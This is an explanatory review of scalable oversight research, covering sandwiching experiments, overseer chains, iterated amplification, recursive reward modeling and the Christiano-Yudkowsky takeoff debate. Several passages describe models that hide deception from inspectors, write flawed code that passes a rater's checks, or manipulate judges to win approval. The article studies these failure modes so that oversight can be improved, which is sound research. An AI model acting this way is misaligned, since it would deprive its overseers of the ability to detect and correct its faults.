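# Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong training across growing capability gaps

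## Supervising a system that is stronger than its supervisor

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Scalable oversight is the part of it that deals with supervising systems that match or exceed their supervisors at the task. Developers mostly pursue alignment by judging a model's work and training the model on those judgments, which helps only while someone can tell good work from bad. In several proposals for going further, people supervise a system they can still judge, and once they trust it, they use it to help supervise a stronger one, and so on. Whether this works depends on how much stronger each system is than its supervisor, and on how long people have before the next system arrives.

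### The training signal

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. This gives it skills but does not determine how it will use them. Developers then train it further on a signal, which may be a label (the correct answer to a question), a rating (a judgement that one reply is better than another) or a reward (a score for each attempt). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used method, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely and poorly rated behaviour less likely. Because training uses only the ratings, a fault that the rater misses has no effect on it.

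Suppose a shopkeeper asks a model for an online shop and gets two complete versions. One is sound, and the other looks a little better but lets any customer open another customer's orders. She clicks through both, finds nothing wrong and picks the better-looking one, so training makes the model more likely to write code like the flawed version. Over thousands of such ratings, the model learns to write code that passes her inspection but can still have flaws she is unable to detect. This can happen even if she is careful and the model is not trying to deceive her.

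Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) describe an extreme case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which a superhuman assistant writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions and is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. Even an expert who could read and understand 500 lines an hour would need 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, to read it all.

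A reviewer can lack knowledge or time. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, argue that people who describe software in ordinary language and leave the programming to a model are weak supervisors because they have limited time and attention, as well as limited expertise. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect time to run short first, because the volume of AI output could overwhelm reviewers long before any of it exceeds expert understanding.

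Scalable oversight has two common definitions. The older one, which Bodkin and colleagues take from a 2016 paper by Amodei and others, concerns the effective use of a limited amount of human oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires.

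### Sandwiching

Testing whether supervision worked requires knowing what good work would have looked like, and for much work beyond human level nobody knows. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called "sandwiching", which Bowman and colleagues turned into an experimental design. Researchers pick a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than specialists. The ordinary participants try to get reliable work out of the model without the specialists' help. When they are convinced they have succeeded, they stop and the specialists grade the result. If it falls short, the researchers revise the method and repeat the exercise. They want a method that non-experts could apply correctly at the first attempt, because nobody could catch the mistake if the system were more capable than the specialists too.

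Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant and two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge that the participants lacked. QuALITY asks about stories of some 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but the participants had only five minutes. They could talk to the assistant however they liked before answering.

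| Accuracy, in percent | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Confidence-weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Published estimate for experts, without the time limit | 90.0 | 93.5 |

An unreliable model and an underqualified person did better together than either did alone, but the conditions were favorable. In each group of five participants, the researchers excluded one who had outperformed the model unaided, so the results cover only four people per task. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which a supervisor of a superhuman system would not. Even so, they were overconfident. Their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent on 84 of the MMLU questions,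 but it was right on only 81 percent of those. This gap between confidence and accuracy matters more than the average score when deciding whether to trust a system.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data and offered a less hopeful interpretation. On MMLU, participants who exchanged more than one turn with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions may simply have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits participants relying on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model told them. A person and a model working this way can be more accurate together than either is alone, even if the person never detects an error by the model, but this advantage shrinks as models come to know whatever people know. Recchia and colleagues then gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and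 the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language, so that few would know the answers beforehand. Talking to a model raised their accuracy from 0.55 to 0.71. The model alone scored 0.75, so participants would have done better by always accepting its answer.

Zhou and colleagues applied sandwiching to software. They graded the requirements document that precedes the code, because reviewing a large codebase takes substantial expertise and programming faults obscure whether the model understood the request. Their system breaks a vague request into a tree of small questions, which the user answers by choosing or ranking options or by replying "don't know" or "don't care". With Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the document, the share of the user's true requirements that it satisfied rose from 0.359 after free conversation to 0.554. Free conversation was a weak baseline, since Google's coding tool scored 0.464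 with no conversation at all. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain over the tool without conversation was small, from 0.597 to 0.618. In these runs, another language model played the user and was given the true requirements. The method helps a weak supervisor say what she wants, but a competent reviewer still has to check the finished code.

### Chains, stages and gaps

Sandwiching examines one act of supervision at one level of difficulty, but a plan for supervising much stronger systems needs many in a row. A few terms help to keep the parts of such a plan distinct. An *overseer* is the person, model or combination of both whose judgments train or check a system. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) also allows for ensembles of imperfect evaluators. An *overseer chain* is a sequence in which each system, once people trust it, helps to supervise the next,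 stronger one. Each link is a *stage*, which includes training a system, checking it and deciding whether to trust it. The *capability gap* is how much stronger the supervised system is than its overseer on a stated measure. The size of the gap depends on the measure. On MMLU, the model in Bowman and colleagues' experiment was level with the average participant when asked directly and eight points ahead with better prompting. *Cycle time* is the calendar time available for one stage.

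A chain of oversight can break in two ways. The first is a *capability jump*, an unusually large gap between one stage and the next. The overseer then cannot follow the new system's work using the checks that worked on the previous one, and may not notice. The failure can spread, because a system that people wrongly trust becomes part of the next overseer. The second is a cycle that is too short. Even when the gap is small, people need time to collect judgments, look for failures, trace their causes and retrain. If the next system is due before they finish, they have to decide whether to trust the current one with less evidence.

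Smaller steps narrow the capability gap between the overseer and the system it supervises, but they also leave less time to deal with each gap. Suppose capability rises by *D* points over a period *T*, developers divide the rise into *n* equal stages, and each trusted system oversees the next at full strength. The gap at each stage is then *D*/*n* and the cycle time is *T*/*n*. A rise of 60 points in a year could be divided into three four-month stages of 20 points each, or twelve one-month stages of 5 points each. The ratio of gap to cycle time is *D*/*T*, the speed of progress, whatever the value of *n*. More stages also mean more occasions on which someone can trust the wrong system.

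Developers also can't always choose *n*. A chain with small steps needs systems of intermediate strength, and a single new training method might make a model skip several levels. If the method allows it, developers could sometimes fill in the missing levels by deliberately training weaker versions.

### Continuous does not mean slow

Writers on AI use *takeoff* for the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Its continuity and its speed both matter to an overseer chain, but the usual terms don't clearly separate them. A takeoff is *continuous* if progress contains no large jumps, so that each system is about as capable as the earlier trend would suggest, and *discontinuous* if some system is far above that trend. *Slow* and *fast*, in their ordinary sense, describe how much calendar time passes. The research group AI Impacts describes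 the scale in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, on which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

Much of the confusion comes from a second meaning of "slow". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Because this definition concerns the order in which growth rates appear, a takeoff could satisfy it and still be over within a decade, too quickly to count as slow on Bostrom's scale. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects to the usage because listeners predictably take it to mean more time. Its author weakly expects less time, because AI systems speed up AI development throughout a smooth takeoff but contribute little until near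 the end of a sharp one. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post on a model of AI progress, similarly argues that if the curves for the two takeoffs are overlaid, the gradual one is higher at every point. These are arguments about what to expect, not measurements, but they show that a "continuous" takeoff does not guarantee more time.

If "slow" and "fast" refer only to calendar time, large capability gaps and short cycles are separate dangers to a chain of overseers. When progress is continuous but fast, each system is only a little stronger than its overseer, but a new one may be due every month. When progress is discontinuous but slow, people may have years to prepare and then face a system far beyond anything their checks were built for. Evidence that progress is continuous is therefore a reason to worry less about gaps, but it doesn't show how much time there will be between systems.

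### Which gap has to close

The description "the overseer is slightly weaker than the system" fits some of the main oversight schemes better than others, because the gap each has to bridge lies in a different place.

- **Iterated amplification** has a person, helped by copies of the previous model, train the next one, so the gap lies between that assisted person and the trainee, and the aim is an overseer at least as strong as the trainee.
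- **Debate** has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, who may be very far behind both, but the debaters have to be closely matched with each other.
- **Weak-to-strong training** has a strong model learn from a weaker model's labels, so it has to bridge the distance between what those labels convey and what the strong model already knows.

In amplification, the plan has failed if the overseer is weaker than the model it trains. In debate, "slightly weaker" is too strict a description of the judge, who can be much weaker than the debaters, and it leaves out the need for the debaters to be evenly matched. Weak-to-strong training does start with a weaker overseer, but Burns and colleagues were interested in very large gaps, which they compare to a third-grader supervising a twelfth-grader. The supervisor only needs to draw out what the student has already learned and doesn't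 have to teach it anything new.

These protocols are still research proposals. Bodkin and colleagues, writing in October 2026, report no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using them in production. Judging whether one of them could support a chain requires knowing what gap it assumes, between which parties and on what measure, what happens when one step is much larger than that gap, and what happens when the next system is ready before people have finished checking the last.

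## Iterated amplification, where each overseer is built from the previous model

In iterated amplification, the overseer is a person helped by copies of the latest model, so each improvement in the model also strengthens the overseer. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks that nobody can do or judge directly, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Waiting to see how such decisions turn out takes years, which is too slow for training. Training on a quicker signal, such as user satisfaction, rewards a model for manipulating its users.

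### One question through two rounds

Call the person H and the model after *n* rounds A(*n*). *Amplification* is the step in which H answers questions with the help of copies of A(*n*), and *distillation* trains one fast model to reproduce the answers of this slower team. One round is then

A(*n*+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A(*n*))).

In detail:

1. H receives a question and writes a subquestion whose answer would help.
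2. A copy of A(*n*) answers it. H reads the answer and asks another subquestion, up to a fixed number.
3. H combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers collect many questions with their final answers and train A(*n*+1) to give such answers directly, without the subquestions.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a city choosing between two designs for a transit system. Suppose A(0) can only imitate the quick answers that H would give unaided. In the first round, H splits "Which design is better?" into three parts: which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. Copies of A(0) reply with snap judgments, and H weighs them. H also answers narrower questions in this round, such as "Which design costs less?", by asking A(0) about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, then adding up the estimates. Developers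 train A(1) on all of H's answers.

In the second round, H gets the original question again and asks the same three subquestions. A(1) now answers the cost subquestion roughly as well as H did with three helpers, so its reply already takes construction, maintenance and disruption into account. H reaches a better verdict with no more work than before, and A(2) learns to give that verdict directly. If every distillation were perfect, A(1) would match a team of four people and A(2) a team of 13, since each of H's three assistants would have three of their own. A(10) would match a team of 88,573.

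H has to take part because nothing outside the process defines a good answer. Weighing lower cost against lost usefulness is a value judgment, and Christiano and colleagues hope the model will learn such judgments along with the skills. Splitting a task among copies of the model doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10 percent better than one, the next model can still learn from them. In OpenAI's description, people start with tasks small enough to do without help, move on to slightly larger ones, and, if all goes well, end up with a fully automated system.

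### Humans consulting copies of themselves

Christiano named the idealized end point of this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* describes a person with a machine that answers any question exactly as she would if she could consult such a machine. This creates an endless tree of people, each passing subquestions down to the next level. Christiano considered HCH his best precisely specified model of "a human's enlightened judgment", though a pretty problematic one.

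*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) explains that training leads towards HCH because HCH is the fixed point of amplification, where giving the person copies of the model no longer improves on the model's own answers. Reaching it would take a perfect predictor, with infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. HCH is therefore a theoretical ideal to reason about. If even this ideal tree were unsafe or incapable, better training would not fix the method.

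Hubinger argues that the method is safe because all the optimization in the tree comes from people, whom developers can choose and instruct. Together, those people might still carry out a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose. The method's capability depends on whether people can always break hard tasks into easier ones. It will not solve any problems that require a flash of insight no tree of people can reproduce.

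A large tree also gives a misleading or manipulative message more chances to spread, because one corrupted member can pass it on. Christiano has considered limiting each member to a set of possible inputs small enough that researchers could hope to verify that none is harmful. He guessed that a set of 10<sup>8</sup> would probably be safe, which is about the number of two-word phrases possible with a 10,000-word vocabulary. People restricted in this way could no longer use the unspoken knowledge they bring to a task when they see all of it.

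### The 2018 experiments

In amplification, the model learns from a team that includes the model itself, so it is not obvious that training will converge. Christiano and colleagues tested whether it does on five algorithmic puzzles, using a hand-written program instead of a person to split up the questions.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after many repeats of one fixed shuffle? | Find its place after half the repeats, then continue from there | 7,000 |
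| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | Evaluate the two variables it depends on, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group that contains a given point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network? | Find the first point on the path, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
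| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all binary strings that fit a pattern? | Fill the first open position with 0 and then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

Four processes ran at the same time. The program answered sampled questions with the model's help, and the researchers recorded how it split each question. A second network learned to predict the program's decisions, which reduced the number of calls to the program. This predictor and the model together produced many questions and answers, and the model trained on them. The model answered at random at first, then learned the questions that the program could handle alone, and then harder ones. The program got elementary facts, such as where a single shuffle moves an item, directly from the data. The researchers started with puzzles of size 8 and raised the size towards 64 whenever the model predicted at least 85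 percent of its training answers correctly.

The comparison models learned from the correct answers in the ordinary way. Amplification learned all five tasks without an answer key, though it used about twice the computation per question and, at worst, modestly more training steps. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification needed only the thousands of splits in the table. If this carries over to real problems, showing a model how to divide a question could take far less work than supplying the answers.

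Christiano and colleagues say their results might not carry over to realistic tasks. The experiments used a program that already knew how to split each puzzle, so they provide no evidence that people can split interesting problems, or that a model could learn the messy ways people would do it. Grading was easy because a computer could work out the puzzles' answers, which isn't true of the intended tasks. The researchers could also choose training questions that covered the subquestions the program would ask, whereas the designers of a realistic application would have to build such a set around the questions they care about. The experiments didn't test whether an overseer could catch a model that was hiding something.

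### How strong the overseer has to be

For training to continue, H with copies of A(*n*) only has to outperform A(*n*) alone, but trusting the result requires more. Hubinger analyses a version in which, each time the training target changes, the amplified overseer also inspects the model for deceptive or catastrophic behavior, using tools for examining the model's internal workings. This schedule guarantees that the overseer is at least as strong as any target the model has learned to imitate, but not that it is at least as strong as the model itself, which may end up stronger than its target.

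The model can overtake its target by finding a more compact way to produce the same answers. Hubinger thinks the method needs significant compression to compete with other ways of training AI, so developers can't simply forbid it. Suppose A(*n*) scores 50 and H with several copies of it scores 55. If training a model to imitate this team yields a score of 54, the team is still ahead as overseer. But if the model finds a better method during training and scores 70, a team that scores 55 has to inspect it. H could consult copies of the new model, which might lift the team above 70, but the inspection would then depend on the model being inspected.

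Even an overseer stronger than the model it inspects may not be enough, because hiding a fault could be easier than finding one. Hubinger thinks the outcome depends heavily on the inspection tools. He also notes that a model that has become deceptive may start to hide its deception, so inspections have to be frequent enough to catch deception as it first appears. He suggests checking for a simpler property that would rule deception out, such as the model choosing its output to match a fixed standard regardless of the consequences.

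### Whether capability grows smoothly during training

Frequent inspection helps only if the model changes little between inspections. In an online discussion of this kind of oversight, a proponent argued that training would be slow and continuous, so an amplified version of some earlier model could always oversee the current one. If a harmful strategy takes at least *r* training steps to develop, the overseer can search the models from that period for the last acceptable one and retrain from there. It can use binary search instead of examining every model. An overseer that was merely unsure about a model could retrain it to be easier to inspect.

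A critic questioned whether training would stay smooth. People sometimes improve things in leaps, the critic argued, so algorithms that can leap must exist, and researchers or AI systems might discover them. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network in many small steps. The critic imagined adding a component that recognizes where those steps are heading and jumps there directly. The early rounds could also be vulnerable because the model and overseer are both still weak, and even a moderately clever training process might outdo them. The proponent would rely on human inspectors with good tools in those rounds, and would be "fairly surprised" if future methods were not smooth.

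Both sides were predicting how methods that didn't exist yet would work. Even if the critic is wrong about leaps, the proponent's plan can fail because smooth training can still go faster than the overseer can inspect the model. Assume a run of 100,000 steps in which a harmful strategy needs 1,000 steps to develop. The overseer then has to inspect the model about 100 times. At a day each, the inspections take more than three months, however quickly the computers finish the training. Repeatedly halving the search range can locate a known fault among 1,000 models in about ten tests, but someone first has to notice that there is a fault. The smoothness here is between steps within one training run, whereas Christiano's argument about takeoff concerns progress from one system to the next.

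### Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubted that any single version of the scheme could meet all its requirements at once. MIRI published his critique in 2018 with Christiano's replies inserted. Yudkowsky warned that he might be criticizing a distorted version of Christiano's view.

He expects agreement on his first point, that a system of well-meaning parts need not act well as a whole. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating symbols, and the room gives sensible answers in Chinese. The person inside doesn't influence the answers. Similarly, a kind and honest worker who performs one small step of a computation can't steer it towards good ends if she doesn't understand what it is doing.

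Yudkowsky's test case involves agents who each work for a single day, because collecting enough training examples would be impractical if each took a person a month. Such an agent starts with arithmetic and can understand algebra by evening. Yudkowsky asks how a large number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that nobody can use without understanding calculus. He sees no way except by operating a larger program that none of them understands, in which case their good intentions would not determine what the program does. If they instead train something much smarter than themselves to win their approval, he expects it to manipulate them.

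Christiano replied that he does not assume that good parts make a good whole. In his view, misalignment results from specific optimization pressures in a system. He wants to start with weak agents that are free of harmful optimization, combine them in ways that add capability without introducing any, and repeat. He conceded that well-meaning agents can jointly carry out a harmful optimization, and that the scheme would then still face the problem it was meant to solve. He thought the disagreement was about whether cognitive work can be split into parts, and hoped to resolve it with experiments on simple tasks about which the two had different intuitions. The puzzles in the 2018 paper do not settle this, because their solutions were already known to split neatly.

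### Whether small errors grow

Yudkowsky liked the proposal's use of imitation. An exact copy of a trustworthy person is as trustworthy as the original, whereas a system trained towards a measurable goal might also do anything else. For example, a program can pass every test of solving a Rubik's Cube while making the computer's memory emit mobile phone signals that nobody notices. But imitating something exactly is harder than outperforming it. People are much smarter than pocket calculators and still can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A model able to copy a person exactly would therefore have to be extremely powerful before the scheme had aligned it.

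How far an inexact imitation can be trusted depends on the kind of error. Yudkowsky would largely trust a copy of Christiano that was known to be slightly less intelligent and otherwise the same, but not one that merely fools a human examiner, since it could differ in any way the examiner can't detect. From the second round on, the model also has to imitate a team that contains imperfect imitations, and he asked whether good intentions would survive that too.

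Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible and said he did not rely on it. He expected imperfect copies to "mess up all over the place" and wanted to ensure that losing competence didn't also make them harmful. He counted on two things to prevent this: an overseer who is smarter than the model and can see into its reasoning, and methods for finding the situations in which a model would behave worst. He considered both hard problems and said that proof that either was impossible would largely convince him his approach was doomed. His defense depends on the overseer being smarter than the model, which Hubinger's analysis doesn't guarantee.

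Neither estimated how quickly errors would build up. A simple calculation with assumed numbers shows what that rate depends on. Suppose every answer needs three subanswers, one wrong subanswer makes the whole answer wrong, and each round adds a 1 percent chance of a new mistake. If errors are independent and A(0) is right 99 percent of the time, accuracy after each further round is 0.99 times the cube of the previous accuracy. Now suppose a check between rounds corrects a fixed share of the model's wrong answers.

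| Accuracy, in percent | No correction | Half of errors corrected | Nine-tenths corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A(0) | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| A(1) | 96.1 | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| A(2) | 87.8 | 96.6 | 99.8 |
| A(3) | 66.9 | 94.7 | 99.8 |
| A(4) | 29.6 | 92.0 | 99.9 |
| A(5) | 2.6 | 88.5 | 99.9 |

Small error rates roughly triple in each round because every answer depends on three others, so the check has to remove more than two-thirds of the errors to keep them from growing. With *k* subanswers, the threshold is about 1 − 1/*k*, so larger teams need better checking. If the check catches only half the errors, accuracy declines more slowly but still drifts towards about 62 percent.

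Real errors may spread less readily than this. One bad estimate of maintenance costs often leaves the choice between two transit designs unchanged, and H may notice when answers conflict. The program in the 2018 experiments returned a question mark when subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. On permutation powering, Christiano and colleagues found that adding a level of splitting reduced accuracy only slightly. However, assuming that errors are independent understates how far some of them spread. A misconception shared by H and the model appears in every copy and passes every check, and a fault that the model conceals may do the same. For such errors, the column without correction is the better guide, no matter how well the check catches ordinary mistakes. Checking also takes time, and when developers skip it to meet a deadline, the next round multiplies any errors left uncorrected.

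### Why Go is an uncertain precedent

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) pointed out that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had already succeeded with a similar loop. The program has a network that suggests moves. Before each move, it runs 1,600 steps of a search through possible continuations, guided by those suggestions and by a prediction of who will win. The search acts as the amplification because it finds better moves than the network alone. In the distillation step, the network is trained to predict the move that the search will choose. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

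Yudkowsky objected that the rules of Go give AlphaGo's search an exact standard for who has won. He imagined a Go network that plays somewhat better the longer it runs. Someone could train a second network to jump to the state the first reaches after 100 iterations, then repeat the process from there. Without an outside measure of good play, he argued, this can only approach the evaluations that the original network would eventually converge to, which may be poor. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he believed that people would eventually arrive at good enough answers.

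Charlie Steiner made a similar point in the comments when Christiano reposted the essay in 2019. He argued that a game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random, which provides a signal that iterated amplification lacks. Christiano granted that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said that this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments. Those experiments were stable without a score for the final answers, but they were also grounded in elementary facts that came directly from the data. A person comparing transit designs can consult some facts like these, but none of them determines how to weigh cost against usefulness.

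Safety measures could also make the method too slow to matter. Yudkowsky recalled a proposal to make imitation trustworthy by training a million varied predictors and discarding those caught predicting falsely, and he objected to the millionfold overhead. Christiano had also become pessimistic about that idea and thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal. In a comment on the 2019 post, Ofer estimated how much longer a developer would need to build a highly capable AI with a safe version of amplification than by the fastest route, giving a 5 percent chance of at most twice as long and a 30 percent chance of at most ten times as long. Christiano had been more hopeful in 2017, when he gave the basic strategy perhaps a 50 percent chance of eventually producing harmless agents that match the state of the art. These are personal guesses, but they matter for a chain of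 overseers because a developer who falls far behind will face competitors' systems before its own next stage is ready.

### Recursive reward modeling

In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modeling, a close relative of amplification. Developers train one model to predict how people would rate an outcome, then use reinforcement learning to train an agent to score well on those predictions. When outcomes become too complex for people to rate unaided, agents trained in the same way on easier tasks help them. Because the assisted person only has to judge the work, not demonstrate it, an agent can become better at the task than its overseer, provided that evaluating the work remains easier than doing it. Training also rewards the agent for exploiting any mistake in the ratings, so Yudkowsky's worry about a system that wins approval by manipulating its judges applies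 here too.

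## How the case for gradual takeoff grew alongside iterated amplification

Christiano developed iterated amplification in the same years that he became a leading defender of gradual takeoff. The two ideas seem to fit together because amplification builds each overseer from the previous model, and if progress is gradual, there will always be a previous model nearly as strong as the new one. But Christiano's own texts connect them more loosely than they would if the method depended on the forecast.

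### Where his texts connect the two ideas

In a November 2016 blog post, Christiano urged researchers to prepare for "prosaic" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replicate human behavior and is built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He gave this a chance of more than 10 percent. He argued that work could start at once because the existing alignment ideas depended only weakly on the details that were still unknown. He thought having the finished AI to study might make researchers several times more efficient, but it wouldn't take them from having no idea how to proceed to having an answer. He listed surprisingly rapid progress among the things that would make matters more dangerous, and his argument for starting early didn't require progress to be gradual.

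Christiano (2018) published the forecast of gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* on 24 February, eight months before the amplification paper appeared. The passages that Yudkowsky later answered discuss technology, investment and economic growth, and none of them proposes a way to supervise an AI.

Both ideas appear in a podcast interview from later that year, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. Christiano expected the first developers of advanced AI to work in a world that "already contains quite a lot of AI that's almost as good", so they would have little slack and could not be picky about how they used their systems. In a separate answer, he described amplification and the hope that its overseer would always be smarter than the AI in training. Competition connects the two answers, since Christiano called competitive pressure, in some sense, the only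 reason there is a problem. Either developers would have to agree to resist that pressure, or researchers would have to find a way to build AI that is both maximally effective and reliably beneficial. Amplification is an attempt to build such AI, and gradual takeoff makes it more urgent because no developer is far enough ahead to use a slow, safe method.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano came closer to the idea of an overseer chain. He contrasted his goal with MIRI's, which he took to be a guarantee that nobody ever creates unaligned intelligences. He only wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as people were in when they built it. Each generation would then have to prepare only its successor, so the original builders would not need a permanent solution.

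The most direct link comes from another podcast interview, in which Christiano told Filan (2021) that little calendar time may pass before something drastic happens every month. He said that this transition goes well only if AI systems look out for human interests throughout, and that it is a long time for those systems because they do a great deal of thinking in it. He distinguished it from an earlier period, when AI is not yet competent enough to help much with the risks and people do most of the work. This describes a handover to successive AI systems during a takeoff that is both gradual and fast, although he doesn't name amplification there as the way to do it.

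Christiano does not make gradual takeoff a condition for amplification in any of these passages. He still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to the blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so he also had reason to want a method that works without gradual takeoff.

### A slightly worse version comes first

The argument for gradual takeoff is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because worse versions are easier to build. That slightly worse AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power as the better one. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world that AI had already changed. On the opposing view, as Christiano described it, earlier systems matter little by comparison, and growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent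 with no period of 30 percent growth in between.

In Christiano's argument, investors' incentives make takeoff gradual. He reasoned that if someone can raise a sum *X* to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half of *X* for an AI that could merely transform it, because the investor would collect six months of enormous profits. He likewise expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to exist before AI that is great at it.

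Christiano thinks history mostly supports the first step, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Evolution is a harder case because chimpanzees have brains much like ours but nothing like our technology, which suggests that a small change in design can produce an enormous change in ability. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make every early AI as useful as they can. This is a reason AI might develop differently, but it doesn't rule out a similar threshold.

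### The economic test

Christiano made the forecast checkable by defining a slow takeoff as one in which a four-year doubling of world output comes before the first one-year doubling. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. AI Impacts generalized the rule: before output doubles in *n* years, it should already have completed a doubling in 4*n* years or less. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19 percent a year.

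Three invented growth paths show what the four-year test picks out.

| Growth in five successive years, in percent | Output after four years, relative to the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 20, 30, 50, 100 | 2.6 | Slow takeoff |
| 3, 3, 4, 10, 100 | 1.2 | Fast takeoff |
| 3, 3, 3, 84, 100 | 2.0 | Slow takeoff |

The third path passes the test even though its first three years look ordinary. It would fail the eight-year version, because the first doubling within two years begins with the 84 percent year, and the eight years before that, at 3 percent each, add only 27 percent. Even so, a doubling that takes four calendar years guarantees much less than four years of warning.

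The test also measures the economy, but an overseer has to deal with a particular model. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to keep AI from noticeably raising output, so growth would stay near 5 percent a year until the world ended within seconds. Even if he is wrong, a laboratory could train a model far beyond its predecessor while total output rose smoothly, because most firms hadn't yet adopted either model.

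### What amplification needs from gradual progress

Rounds of amplification are different from the steps of a takeoff. Christiano has said that the rounds should run in parallel with ordinary training and take exactly as long as it does. A(*n*) and A(*n*+1) would then be two states of a model within one training run, perhaps only days apart. A laboratory could in principle go through a smooth series of rounds while building a model far ahead of all others. Gradual progress across the industry also wouldn't prevent a sudden change within one laboratory's run.

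Amplification needs usable precursors, models that can help the human overseer before the model in training becomes too strong for her to oversee alone. Gradual takeoff makes such models more likely to exist somewhere. A developer whose own training run skipped that level of capability might then borrow one as an assistant, if someone had already established that it could be trusted.

Gradual takeoff makes the competitiveness requirement harder to meet. Christiano has estimated that a safe system must be about 90 percent as efficient as its unsafe alternatives. A developer with a lead of several years could fall well short of that and still finish first. But in the world he described to 80,000 Hours, many rivals have systems almost as good, so even a modest slowdown could put the safer developer behind.

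The method also has to carry over from one generation to the next. Amplification is designed for roughly the current kind of machine learning, so a different technique could make it useless. Prosaic AI assumes that advanced systems will be built with roughly current techniques, which is separate from assuming that progress will be gradual. A new technique might at first be only slightly better than the old one, and a familiar technique might produce a large jump when a developer spends far more on it.

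Whatever the pace of takeoff, amplification would need people who can split hard questions into easier ones, distillation that introduces no harmful behavior, and inspections that catch such behavior if it appears. Gradual progress may give researchers more chances to work on these problems, but it doesn't solve any of them.

### Yudkowsky's answer

In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage and then debated it with Christiano. MIRI (2021) published the exchange that November. Much of their dispute (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) is about economic growth, but several of Yudkowsky's objections apply directly to a chain of overseers.

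He accepted that earlier versions would exist but didn't think they had to come much earlier. About an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile of uranium and graphite that almost did. The reaction dies out if each fission triggers 0.999 others on average, but grows if it triggers 1.001. By analogy, he expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to precede AI that is great at it by a month, or possibly an hour. Nobody would have time to check the earlier system and use it as an overseer. Christiano expected a much longer interval. He argued that if some system could improve itself explosively in a day, a system years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have gone first.

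Yudkowsky also distinguished a precursor's technology from its abilities. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, contained little new technology, but he thought it broke the trend in how well programs played. An overseer built from 95 percent of the new model's components might similarly have far less than 95 percent of the model's ability to judge difficult work. Christiano disputed the size of the break in Go and attributed it to the move from lone programmers to a large, well-funded team, which can't happen again in a field where everyone already spends heavily. Yudkowsky replied that breakthroughs, like the Wright brothers' airplane, often occur at the edge of a big field, where few people are investing.

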